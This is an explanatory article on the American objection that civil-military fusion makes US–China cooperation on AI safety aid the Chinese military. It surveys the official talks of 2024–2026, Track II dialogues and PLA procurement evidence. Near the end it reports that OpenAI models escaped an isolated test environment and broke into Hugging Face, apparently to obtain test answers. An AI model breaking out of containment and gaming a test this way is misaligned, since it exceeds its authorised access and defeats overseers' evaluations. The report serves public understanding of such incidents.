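# The civil-military fusion objection to US–China cooperation on civilian AI safety

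## Civil-military fusion and the US–China talks on AI safety

Civil-military fusion is China's state strategy for sharing technology, people and facilities between its civilian economy and its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Most US documents use the term "military-civil fusion"; both phrases translate the Chinese *junmin ronghe*. Some American officials and analysts cite the strategy as a reason not to cooperate with China on AI safety. They argue that if the Chinese state can transfer anything useful from a civilian laboratory to the PLA, then an American who helps a Chinese colleague make AI safer also helps the PLA, even if neither intends it. Participants in such exchanges reply that discussing safety reveals little that an army could use.

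For years, the dispute over civil-military fusion was mostly about meetings between scholars. In 2026 it extended to government talks, when Washington and Beijing opened an official dialogue on AI. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models.

### From arms factories to a national strategy

China's efforts to link its civilian and military industries predate the term "civil-military fusion." Under Mao Zedong, China kept its arms industry separate from the civilian economy, with its own ministries, factories and research institutes. Deng Xiaoping opened it up from the late 1970s, largely to give idle plants something to sell, and factories that had made weapons began to make motorcycles, refrigerators and cameras. By the end of the century, firms selling electronics and software to ordinary customers had begun to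 outpace the state arms makers, so transfers from civilian to military industry had become the more valuable kind. Jiang Zemin's government tried to draw military potential out of civilian industry, and Hu Jintao used the word "fusion" for that aim in his report to the Communist Party's 2007 congress.

In March 2015 Xi Jinping, party leader since 2012, told PLA delegates to China's legislature that civil-military fusion was now a national strategy. In January 2017 the Politburo created a central commission, chaired by Xi, to direct it, and that October the party wrote the strategy into its constitution. Ministries and state arms groups had hindered earlier efforts because they had little reason to share contracts or secrets. With Xi as chair, the commission could, at least on paper, overrule them.

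AI became part of China's civil-military fusion strategy almost immediately. In July 2017, the State Council issued a national AI plan that made fusion one of its main tasks. The plan called for military and civilian users to transfer AI technology to each other and to build and share research resources together.

The means are fairly ordinary ones, and other countries use versions of most of them:

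- Universities and companies set up joint laboratories with military institutes, so that civilian researchers work on defence problems and defence researchers get at civilian equipment.
- The PLA opened part of its procurement to private firms. Since 2015 it has run a public website that lists some of its equipment needs, though a firm that wants sensitive work must still obtain security clearance and other licences.
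- Standards bodies write common technical standards, so that a component or data format designed for the civilian market fits a military system without a redesign.
- Central and local governments run investment funds that pool state money with private capital and put it into companies whose products have both kinds of customer.

The phrase "civil-military fusion" became rarer in top-level documents from about 2020. Xi's report to the party congress of October 2022 instead used "integrated national strategic system and capabilities", which had appeared alongside "fusion" in his report five years earlier. Some foreign analysts think Beijing dropped the older label because it had begun to attract sanctions. The newer one is also broader, covering areas such as supply chains, reserves and wartime mobilisation. Beijing still aims to draw on civilian technology to strengthen the military, and local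 governments and companies still use the older name.

The strategy's implications for research with foreigners are less clear. Stokes (2024), in *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, told a US congressional commission that fusion is meant to appropriate selected private advances for the PLA, including some that Chinese organisations developed with international research partners. The objection to cooperation on AI safety stems from this concern about jointly developed research. Stokes also called the programme's scope ambiguous in practice, and its effectiveness is disputed.

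AI suits civil-military fusion better than most technologies do. The PLA wants to build AI and related technologies into the whole force, which it calls "intelligentization", and many of the uses it has in mind have civilian counterparts. Stokes pointed to Chinese commercial drone companies, whose skill in flying AI-dependent swarms could pass to the military quickly. Stokes also expected the PLA to adopt AI for maintenance and logistics fairly early because the commercial versions are so similar. These examples show why an American official might start from suspicion, but none of them concerns safety research, and whether the suspicion holds for an exchange about safety depends on what the exchange contains.

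### Track I and Track II

Diplomats call talks between governments Track I. The participants speak under instructions, and their agreements commit their governments politically even when they have no legal force. Track II talks are unofficial and involve scholars, former officials and technical experts, who commit only themselves. They can say things that serving officials cannot, test whether the other side would reject an idea, and brief their governments afterwards. The best-known US–China Track II dialogue on AI is between the Brookings Institution in Washington and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

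Track I and Track II are not sharply separated, which is much of Track II's value to its supporters and part of what worries its critics. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026), an issue of the newsletter AI Safety in China, gives an example. In January 2026 Zhao Hai, a scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, used the World Economic Forum in Davos to call for a revival of the Track I talks on AI. In February Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference. By May the two governments had agreed to talk, though outsiders cannot show that these appeals led to the agreement.

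### Four levels of exchange

"Cooperation on AI safety" covers activities with very little in common. It helps to sort them by how much technical matter crosses the table.

Risk discussion is the least technical form of cooperation. The two sides talk about which dangers worry them, what their terms mean, what rules they have or want, and where they would draw red lines. They exchange opinions and policies, most of which are already public.

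In an incident notice, one side tells the other that something has gone wrong, for example that an AI agent has escaped its operators' control or that a model has broken into a foreign network. To be useful, the notice must include some facts, such as the time, the kind of system and the likely damage, but it need not include details of how the system was built.

A third kind of exchange is about how models are tested. Before a model is released, its developer or a government institute may give it tasks that would reveal a dangerous ability, such as finding flaws in software, and compare its scores with a threshold. Testers may also attack the model's safeguards to see whether they hold, which is called red-teaming. Two institutes might describe their procedures to each other only in general terms, or they might share the test questions, the software that runs them and the results for particular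 models.

Joint research is the most technical form of cooperation. Researchers from both countries work on the same problem and together produce methods, code, data or trained models, so each side ends up with the results.

Chinese proposals from the spring of 2026 fall mostly within the first three. Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, thought a sweeping framework unrealistic and asked for narrow steps: a dialogue on terminology and risk frameworks, communication about incidents, technical exchanges on safety evaluation, and joint or parallel exercises on AI risk scenarios. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wanted mutual exchange on incident reporting, model evaluation and red-teaming. She added the condition, quoted in the same newsletter, that China would not accept "being folded passively" into assessment or compliance schemes that the United States alone had defined. There is therefore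 interest on both sides in exchanging testing practices, although the two sides may want different things from it.

### The official talks, 2024–2026

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024, as President Joe Biden and Xi had agreed in California the previous November. The delegations came with different aims and left without a joint statement. Six months later, in Lima, the two presidents affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as Lonergan (2026) recalls in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*. That affirmation, a form of risk discussion, remains the clearest result of the Biden-era talks, and neither side had to disclose anything technical to reach it.

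The talks then stopped for two years. Donald Trump, back in office, met Xi in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, and the two agreed to a truce in their trade war. China's account of the meeting listed AI among the fields where cooperation had good prospects, but the presidents did not set up talks on it.

They did so in Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced that the presidents had agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI but gave no details of its scope. Bessent described its purpose fairly narrowly, as keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that he doubted the discussions would be happening if China led the AI race, and that he spoke of putting American best practices and values into the guardrails and rolling them out to the world. This is close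 to the arrangement that Cai had said China would refuse.

Bessent thought the talks could start within four to eight weeks, but they took four months to begin. China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI during a round of trade consultations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Somewhat surprisingly, the talks developed within a trade channel between Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, rather than in a forum of defence officials or AI scientists. This earlier dialogue in the trade channel explains why the documents of the summit that followed established a dialogue but also gave a date for its "next" exchange.

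Xi was in Washington for a state visit that same week, and the two governments announced the same two measures under different names. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due "by November 2026", and a channel between the two governments for "SI incidents". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) describes an AI dialogue, with the next round in November, and a channel for AI-related incidents. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, so the American name does not limit the talks to future machines smarter than people. The White House presented the term as one both sides had agreed to use, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, but China's own announcement used only "AI".

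The incident channel would bring official exchange to the level of notices for the first time, but it began as little more than a promise. Berkowitz noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would call for its use or what each side would tell the other. Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account linked to China's state broadcaster, acknowledged the same gap in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US–China AI dialogue will discuss in November"), which drew on conversations with people close to the Chinese negotiators. The article predicted that the November round would work on a shared grading of risks and on which incidents each side must report, how fast, and with what information. These topics belong to the two least technical levels of exchange and do not include testing.

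Lonergan sees the September agreement as modest, and this seems right. The dialogue and the channel do not restrain either country's AI development, and they have no enforcement or verification. They are closer to the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, which were voluntary steps rivals took to be a little more open with each other so that an accident would not turn into a crisis.

Bessent spoke at the gala dinner of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York on the evening of 10 November, and the Treasury released the text the same day, as Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) records. (Reports dated 11 November refer to this speech.) He said the two sides "expect to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay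 clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), along with practices for keeping human judgment in command of the technology. Such an exchange would extend the official talks to testing practice. But Bessent was only forecasting an exchange, and "best practices" could mean a general description of procedures or much more. China's public summary of the dialogue had not mentioned testing, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out a week later.

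Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, and the understanding they reached concerned military AI. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports two versions of it that Bessent gave the next day. In one, humans should always take part in any military decision made with AI. In the other, no *major* military operation should start without a human, which leaves far more room for autonomous weapons. Both versions go well beyond the nuclear statement of 2024. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. Bessent said that competition between the two countries would not affect it, and in the same interview urged American laboratories to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous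 Chinese models.

It is unclear whether officials also held the November round of the dialogue. Bessent had said in September that senior officials would discuss AI risks and the incident channel in Shenzhen, so the round may have taken place around the summit without being announced. But press accounts of the summit describe an understanding between the two leaders, not a working session. Five days after the summit, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the US–China AI dialogue discuss next?") still described the next dialogue as set for November. It proposed that the two countries turn to what developers must do before they release a system. That topic largely overlaps with Bessent's exchange on testing, which had no published agenda, participants or results as of early December.

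## The case that safety exchanges help the Chinese military

Critics of exchange with China rarely set out their objection in full. Pieced together from what they have said and written, it runs:

1. No dependable wall separates China's civilian AI institutions from the PLA.
2. What people learn in a safety exchange has military uses.
3. Beijing enters cooperation to gain an advantage and will exploit whatever it gets.
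4. So exchanges on civilian AI safety benefit the PLA.

In its strong form, the conclusion is that every exchange helps the PLA, so Americans should hold none. A weaker version is that some exchanges do, so Americans should choose their partners and subjects with care. Stokes, whose testimony raised the worry about jointly developed research, is close to the weaker version. In the same testimony, Stokes called talks with Beijing on AI risk worthwhile and even suggested that the two sides exchange selected information on how they test military AI.

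As a claim of fact, the strong form of the objection, that safety exchanges always help the Chinese military, doesn't follow from its premises. If nothing separates China's civilian and military sectors, information *can* reach the PLA, but some of it may be useless to an army. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that safety technology is frequently dual use, meaning that it has both civilian and military applications. The strong form requires it to be dual use in every case.

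The objection is stronger as a rule of caution. The Americans in these exchanges cannot see what their counterparts do with a conversation after going home, and they may not know which remark about testing will turn out to be useful. At a congressional hearing on AI competition, Thomas Mahnken, who heads a Washington defence think tank, described China as a "fast follower" whose innovation system "feeds on outside innovation" (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025). Someone who accepts that description might reasonably prefer refusing all exchanges to making many judgement calls that the other side has reason to manipulate.

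But even a cautious policy must be weighed against the benefits it gives up. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, imagines a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, and argues that Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. The numbers are invented, but the argument doesn't depend on them. If an accident with a Chinese model could hurt Americans too, a small benefit to the PLA is not enough by itself to rule out an exchange.

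### The Westinghouse precedent

Emily de la Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic make the objection most fully in *Cooperate or Compete* (2024), which they wrote for Force Distance Times when the Biden administration was hinting at cooperation with China on AI safety. Both are senior fellows at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank. They agree that public goods such as health, climate and AI safety would normally call for cooperation, but they think this reasoning fails when one party acts in bad faith. They argue that the Communist Party treats AI as competitive, relevant to the military and zero-sum, so it will use any partnership to acquire technology and shape global standards in its favour.

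Their main example is the AP1000, a nuclear reactor designed by the American company Westinghouse. In 2006 Beijing signed a technology agreement with the United States that put the reactor at the centre of China's nuclear energy programme. Over the next decade, they write, entities tied to the Chinese government stole technical, design and personal data from Westinghouse. By 2020 China had a state-owned competitor to the AP1000, and Chinese leaders were saying it "made no sense" to rely on foreign technology.

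In one respect, the Westinghouse case supports the objection more strongly than its proponents suggest. In 2014 the US Justice Department indicted five PLA officers for hacking American companies, and alleged that one of them had stolen pipe designs for the AP1000 reactor in 2010, while Westinghouse was building plants in China. This suggests that the military itself did some of the stealing, from a firm that was cooperating with China at the time. But Westinghouse had also agreed by contract to hand over much of the reactor's technology, and Chinese engineers developed their larger successor partly from that licensed design. Theft and lawful transfer both helped the Chinese competitor, and it is hard to say how much each contributed.

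The Westinghouse case is also a poor match for most safety exchanges. Westinghouse was selling a product and helping to build it, which meant years of shared engineering work and thousands of documents. Joint AI research could involve similar sharing, but two delegations comparing their lists of dangerous AI abilities would not. Chinese hackers also have strong reasons to attack American AI laboratories even without such talks.

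De la Bruyère and Picarsic also cite China's record on North Korean sanctions, its coal plants and the COVID-19 pandemic, which they think probably began in a Chinese laboratory with American funding. (The origin of the virus remains disputed.) These are examples of broken promises more than of transfers to the PLA. De la Bruyère and Picarsic use them to predict that Beijing would trade "purported cooperation on AI safety" for easier access to American technology and data. They also predict that it would sign agreements that made the United States less competitive, break them, and then ask for more in return for future compliance.

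### Few critics apply fusion to safety talks

De la Bruyère and Picarsic accuse China in that article of passing stolen technology to its military, but they never use the term "civil-military fusion". The omission is typical. Many American officials invoke fusion and quite a few distrust talks with China on AI, but very few public statements from 2025 or 2026 connect the two by name.

The House Select Committee on the CCP is the obvious place to look for this argument. At an early hearing, its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, explained civil-military fusion as putting military needs first in the contest over technology (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2023). The Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, used the phrase in remarks reported by Kharon, a research firm, but he was talking about trade and export controls. In May 2025 the two men asked the Commerce Department to give the US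 AI Safety Institute a larger role against China, including helping to predict Chinese progress. The committee's announcement, *House China Committee Urges Commerce Department to Expand AI Safety Institute's Role* (2025), treats the institute as an instrument of competition. The committee's latest AI investigation, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), concerns American firms that use Chinese models.

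At a committee hearing on economic espionage in June 2026, David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, named academic collaboration as one of the ways China gathers secrets (Magnier, 2026, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*). According to testimony at the hearing, the Chinese military is first in line to benefit. The hearing was not about safety exchanges, but if academic collaboration in general helps the Chinese military in this way, joint safety research could too.

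After the Beijing summit of May 2026, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor that China might not be a trustworthy partner in the new AI dialogue and that the dialogue would probably involve intellectual property theft. His concern is a version of the civil-military fusion objection that leaves out the military. In the same article, Senators Andy Kim, a Democrat, and James Lankford, a Republican, were open to talks. Seventeen senators later urged Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with Xi on guardrails for advanced models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*.

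So the full argument is partly a reconstruction. Its premises have serious public defenders, but people who defend one premise often do not hold the others, and some favour talks. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who now lobbies on AI policy, told the same 2025 hearing as Mahnken that it was a "dereliction of duty" to let the Chinese military buy, steal and download American technology. He then told members that they must consider a narrow dialogue with China if uncontrollable AI seemed imminent.

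### How much crosses from civilian AI to the PLA

The best recent evidence that little separates China's civilian and military AI sectors comes from PLA purchasing. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), analyzes 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The researchers found the notices by keyword search, used language models to sort them and extract the winners, and checked a sample by hand. They counted a wide range of systems as AI-related, from language models and autonomous vehicles to logistics systems.

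The notices named 1,560 winning organisations. McFaul and colleagues examined the 338 that had won at least two contracts, and divided them into state-owned enterprises, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", which are companies that report no state ownership. Nearly three-quarters of the 338 were nontraditional vendors. These companies won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups, and two-thirds of them had been founded after 2010. Still, 11 of the 15 biggest winners were state enterprises or research institutions with defence ties.

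Some universities without well-documented links to the defence sector also won work with clear military uses. Shanghai Jiao Tong University, a civilian institution, signed 14 AI-related defence contracts in the same two years, according to OODA Loop's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*, which summarises a press investigation. One was for a maritime "kill web", a network linking sensors to weapons so that one unit can find a target for another to strike. Others covered tracking fast-moving targets and designing underwater drones.

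All this makes it hard for Americans to know whom they are dealing with. The US government had not sanctioned the vast majority of the nontraditional vendors and research institutions in the CSET data, so a search of the sanctions lists would usually find nothing.

The study cannot show how common military work is among Chinese AI institutions, because it starts from the organisations that won contracts. It used only public notices and almost certainly missed much classified buying. Some of the "nontraditional" firms probably have unreported state ties. The sums were also small, with the 2,090 notices that gave a value totalling $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each. McFaul and colleagues could not tell whether fusion policy had caused the pattern, and contract notices contain no evidence on whether anything learned from foreigners went into the products.

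Moolenaar's warning about DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, concerns a model the PLA could have. A 2025 letter, quoted in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Proposes New Framework to Keep China Dependent on AI*, called a version of DeepSeek's R1 model tuned for the PLA "a feasible option". Anyone could download R1.

#### Tsinghua, Zhipu and the Beijing Academy

The objection is somewhat stronger because several of China's most active participants in international safety work have military connections, or at least the US government thinks they do.

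In 2018 You Zheng, then a vice president of Tsinghua University, wrote that the science and technology arm of China's Central Military Commission had entrusted Tsinghua with building a high-end laboratory for military AI. He presented this as part of the university's contribution to civil-military fusion. CISS is a policy centre at the same university. It does not run the laboratory, but its senior fellows include Zhou Bo, a retired PLA senior colonel. Retired officers are normal in Track II dialogues, and a retired US Marine general, John Allen, helped lead the American side when the Brookings dialogue began.

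Zhipu, a Beijing company also known as Z.ai that grew out of Tsinghua research, signed a set of international safety commitments at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department added it to the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations to which exports of controlled items need a licence. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit laboratory, hosted Western and Chinese scientists for a meeting on catastrophic AI risks in March 2024. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes BAAI's launch of a Chinese safety research network with Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences in February 2025. The Commerce Department added BAAI to the Entity List in March 2025.

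The department gave China's military modernisation as its reason in both cases. It did not publish its evidence, and both organisations rejected the decision. The listings therefore show what Washington believes, which gives American participants good reason for care, but not what either organisation did for the PLA. The department did not claim that safety work had contributed to the modernisation. A listing restricts goods, software and unpublished technical information that fall under export controls. It does not forbid conversation or restrict published research.

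#### The evidence that fusion is patchy

Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai took a much less alarming view of fusion in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), a study for the Center for a New American Security. They called fusion "primarily aspirational". Only a small proportion of private companies had taken part in defence projects. Commercial work usually paid better, licences were hard to get, and the big state arms groups defended their monopolies. China had announced fusion investment funds worth more than $68.5 billion, but some may never have raised or spent the amounts they advertised.

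One of the myths their title refers to is almost exactly the strong form of the objection. It holds that nearly every Chinese enterprise takes part in fusion, so any joint research will probably end up supporting the military. They replied that only a limited share of China's high-tech companies openly worked for the PLA, though the number might grow.

A 2021 summary in Defense One called concerns about military-civil fusion legitimate and noted that Chinese companies had on several occasions acquired sensitive technology and secretly passed it to the military. Kania (2023), in *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, told a congressional commission that fusion might have an especially large effect in newer fields, including AI. More recent CSET data suggest that this expectation of growth was right. They show 1,249 AI-related award notices between May and December 2024, up from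 1,039 in the same months of 2023.

The evidence supports the premise as stated above, because no dependable barrier separates civilian research from the military. But it does not show that everything a civilian researcher hears reaches a weapons designer. McFaul and colleagues themselves want benign collaboration with Chinese institutions to continue. In CSET's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*, Bresnick complained of momentum in Washington toward "the sledgehammer approach because it's easy".

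### American laboratories and Chinese law

American AI companies also work for the US military. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In March 2026 Beijing protested at press reports that the department was discussing partnerships with AI firms for automated reconnaissance of China's power facilities (Zhao 2026, *Beijing expresses concerns over US plan to partner with AI firms*, in the state newspaper China Daily). Kania and Laskai found that Chinese experts consider the United States the country with the highest level of civil-military fusion.

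Military ties alone cannot disqualify a partner, or no leading laboratory in either country could talk to one in the other. A Chinese analyst could make the same argument against sharing safety work with OpenAI. This does not refute the objection, which is about American interests and does not depend on China's behaviour being unusual.

The usual reply is that Chinese organisations have no choice about helping the state. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work, and a company that wanted to refuse could not appeal to an independent court. The US president can also order companies to put defence contracts first, but American companies can say no in public. In 2018, Google declined to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage after its employees protested.

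Kania and Laskai doubted that the text of any law was decisive, because the party-state does not need one to make a company turn over technology, and because fusion in practice seems to rely more on incentives than on coercion. They also argued that coercion could not create the close working relationships that fusion depends on. An order can get the PLA a file, a dataset or a piece of code that a Chinese laboratory already has, but it is a much worse way to get years of willing work from good engineers. Anyone who gives files, data or code to a Chinese laboratory should assume that the PLA can have them on request, whatever the laboratory promised.

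### Geneva and "chips for safety"

The Geneva talks of May 2024 offer some evidence of what Beijing wants from cooperation. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary, that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese side sent foreign policy experts "who were motivated to lift export controls".

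Public statements support this account of the motive. PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China* reports that China's foreign ministry said afterwards that it had taken a "stern stance" on American restrictions in AI, while the American side complained of China's misuse of AI. But Singer's contrast between the delegations is probably too simple. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) shows that Beijing also sent officials from its science and industry ministries and its internet regulator. A national security official and a diplomat led the American team, the South China Morning Post (2024) reported.

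The same newspaper article quotes Tong Zhao, also of Carnegie, on two further Chinese motives: to gain insight and influence, and to look like a responsible power. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that some former US officials also value the renewed talks for what Washington can learn about China's advances and weaknesses. Both governments enter these talks for advantage, so the objection holds only if Beijing gains more than Washington.

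US officials had ruled out technical collaboration for the Geneva talks, according to the newsletter article *U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement*. The export controls did not change.

Beijing's priorities may not have changed much since. In Townhall (2026), Beall described meetings with Chinese party advisers, laboratory directors and strategists. The Chinese side always complained first about export controls, then about limits on renting computing power remotely, then about entity listings, and only then asked to shift the conversation from competition to "managed risk". This is one participant's account, and Beall offered it as proof that American pressure was working, but it fits what happened in Geneva. Singer sees more change, and points out that Shanghai AI Lab now runs its own tests for extreme risks, with results that an Anthropic co-founder found similar to his company's.

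Supporters of talks have mostly conceded this part of the objection. Singer wants Washington to reject any "chips for safety" deal that would ease controls on AI chips in return for Chinese safety commitments. Sheehan, another Carnegie scholar, agrees and adds that a government that does safety work as a half-hearted concession will do it badly. If Chinese officials only want relief from the controls, Sheehan would walk away.

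So far, neither part of de la Bruyère and Picarsic's forecast has come true. The Trump administration let Nvidia resume sales of some AI chips to China in 2025, but in exchange for rare-earth supplies and a share of the revenue, with no promise about AI safety. Neither side agreed to slow anything down at the September 2026 summit, as Lee (2026) observed in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, so the United States gave up no competitive ground there either. The forecast could still come true because the official dialogue runs through a trade channel, and negotiators who deal with tariffs and AI risk in the same round could easily offer a concession on one for a promise on the other.

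## The reply from participants in unofficial dialogues

If unofficial talks help the PLA, that help should be easiest to find in the dialogue between Brookings and CISS. The two have held talks on national security since 2019, and CISS belongs to a university that also works on military AI. Participants have described the talks in public several times, and their accounts give a fair idea of what the two sides have told each other.

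### Fourteen rounds since 2019

Xiao Qian recalled in a Brookings webinar, *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), that Brookings approached Fu Ying about a regular dialogue after a session on AI at the July 2019 World Peace Forum, a security conference that Tsinghua holds in Beijing. The first round followed that October. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue on the American side, said at the same event that the organisers worried about an arms race, because Washington and Beijing hardly talked about AI at the time and each might build up its forces after misreading the other.

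The two teams had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a collection of essays from CISS. They have usually met twice a year, in third countries or, during the pandemic, online. Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China centre, and Colin Kahl named two funders in Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*: the Berggruen Institute, a Los Angeles think tank, and the Minderoo Foundation, the charity of the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest.

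Kahl, a former under secretary of defense for policy, led the American team in early 2025. Its members have included Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, and Meserole, who now heads the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. Xiao counted nearly 30 experts in the Chinese pool, not all of whom attend every round. Most participants who have spoken publicly study security policy rather than build AI models.

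What the participants say reaches both governments. Xiao and Zhu (2024), in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, write that the two think tanks invited official observers and sent summary reports to government departments. This is normal for Track II, but it means that any defence of the dialogue has to rest on what the participants discuss, not on a claim that the Chinese state doesn't hear it.

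### What passed between the two teams

The best-known product of these dialogues is Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), a pair of parallel glossaries that the American and Chinese teams first published in August 2024 and have extended twice since. The first six entries included "lethality" and "autonomous weapons systems". Hass and Kahl explained that for these entries the teams compared definitions that agencies of their own governments had already published. The comparison therefore gave the PLA no information that was not already public.

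A glossary can still be useful. In *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety*, Kimmel, a former US diplomat, warns negotiators that the US and China may use the same safety words for different aims. When Xi Jinping calls for AI that is "secure and controllable", he may mean protecting China's technology from foreign threats as much as protecting users from harm.

The teams have also published papers on military AI. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sisson proposes ways to rank possible AI-related military crises by how urgently they need rules, and Xiao responds in the same publication. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, from September 2026, again pairs an American author with a Chinese one.

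The private sessions matter more to the objection. Schneider wrote scenarios in which an accident with an AI-enabled weapon threatens to start a war, and took care that nobody could tell which country had caused the accident. In later games, Americans and Chinese played on the same team. Xiao and Zhu mention scenarios about autonomous weapons, operations in space and the deep ocean, and language models that advise commanders in battle. An intelligence service would like to know how a former Pentagon official reacts to such a crisis, but this information concerns judgement and intentions, and an engineer could not build anything with it.

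Some sessions were probably more technical. The early rounds covered target identification, training data and system security in AI-enabled weapons, and the two sides exchanged memos on how AI systems fail. Meserole considered those memos among the dialogue's most valuable products. He explained at the Brookings webinar that if each side believes the other doesn't understand how AI fails, each has a reason to skimp on its own safeguards. The teams met for several years before publishing anything, so outsiders largely have to rely on the participants' accounts of how detailed the memos and discussions were.

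The Chinese organisers report the clearest gain for China. Xiao and Zhu write that during the dialogue CISS built a stable research team and "formed an academic community in the field of AI military applications". Not all scholars in that community want less military AI. Qi Haotian, a contributor to the CISS collection, calls it "a powerful tool for enhancing combat effectiveness" in an essay that China-US Focus also published. So the dialogue has probably helped China to think about military AI, though not necessarily to build it. An American might even welcome that, since a PLA whose advisers have spent years on accidental escalation is less likely to enter a war by mistake.

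None of this transfers much capability. However, the record mostly covers weapons and crises, so it is weaker evidence about exchanges on testing civilian models, which would involve different people and material.

### Xiao Qian on shared risk

Xiao has made the fullest public case for cooperation from the Chinese side. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, published just before Trump's visit to Beijing, Xiao (2026) argued that AI-enabled cyberattacks and the misuse of AI in biology threaten both countries, and that neither can manage them alone. Xiao warned that if Washington reads every Chinese advance as an American loss, safety cooperation will become politically difficult just when both countries need it most.

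This answer to the objection is incomplete because de la Bruyère and Picarsic dispute China's good faith. Xiao points to Beijing's policy documents and Chinese scientists' participation in international safety work, but never mentions the PLA or civil-military fusion. Shared risk is a reason to accept some harm from cooperation, but it doesn't help an American estimate how large that harm is.

Xiao argues more convincingly in the same essay that, as AI systems become more autonomous, a government that suffers damage from a foreign system may find it hard to tell a malfunction from a deliberate strike. Distrust makes this danger worse, so it is a poor reason to avoid discussing the danger. The remedy, an incident notice, also requires little technical work.

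### The OpenAI agent and the Chinese model

In September, Xiao (2026) added an example in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Xiao writes that an OpenAI agent escaped during testing and entered the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. A model from Z.ai, the Beijing company on the US Entity List, reportedly helped to contain it. Xiao argues that this shows why international cooperation is important when AI fails unexpectedly.

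OpenAI (2026) confirmed on 21 July that several of its models, one of them unreleased, had broken out of an isolated environment during a test of their hacking ability. They then broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face's security team and AI agents detected and stopped them.

The Chinese model had a narrower role than Xiao's account suggests. Hugging Face explains in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it needed an AI model to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) identifies these models as American. Hugging Face then used Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which anyone can download. The analysis showed what the intruder had done and which credentials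 it had touched. This presumably helped with the clean-up, so "contained with assistance" is not exactly wrong, but it is looser than the company's own description. Some press headlines went further, such as Shen's *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026).

More importantly, the episode involved no cross-border cooperation. Hugging Face, an American company, ran the published Chinese model on its own servers, kept the attack data there, and describes no contact with Z.ai. AsiaOne treated the episode as a matter of competition, in which American safeguards might push customers towards Chinese rivals.

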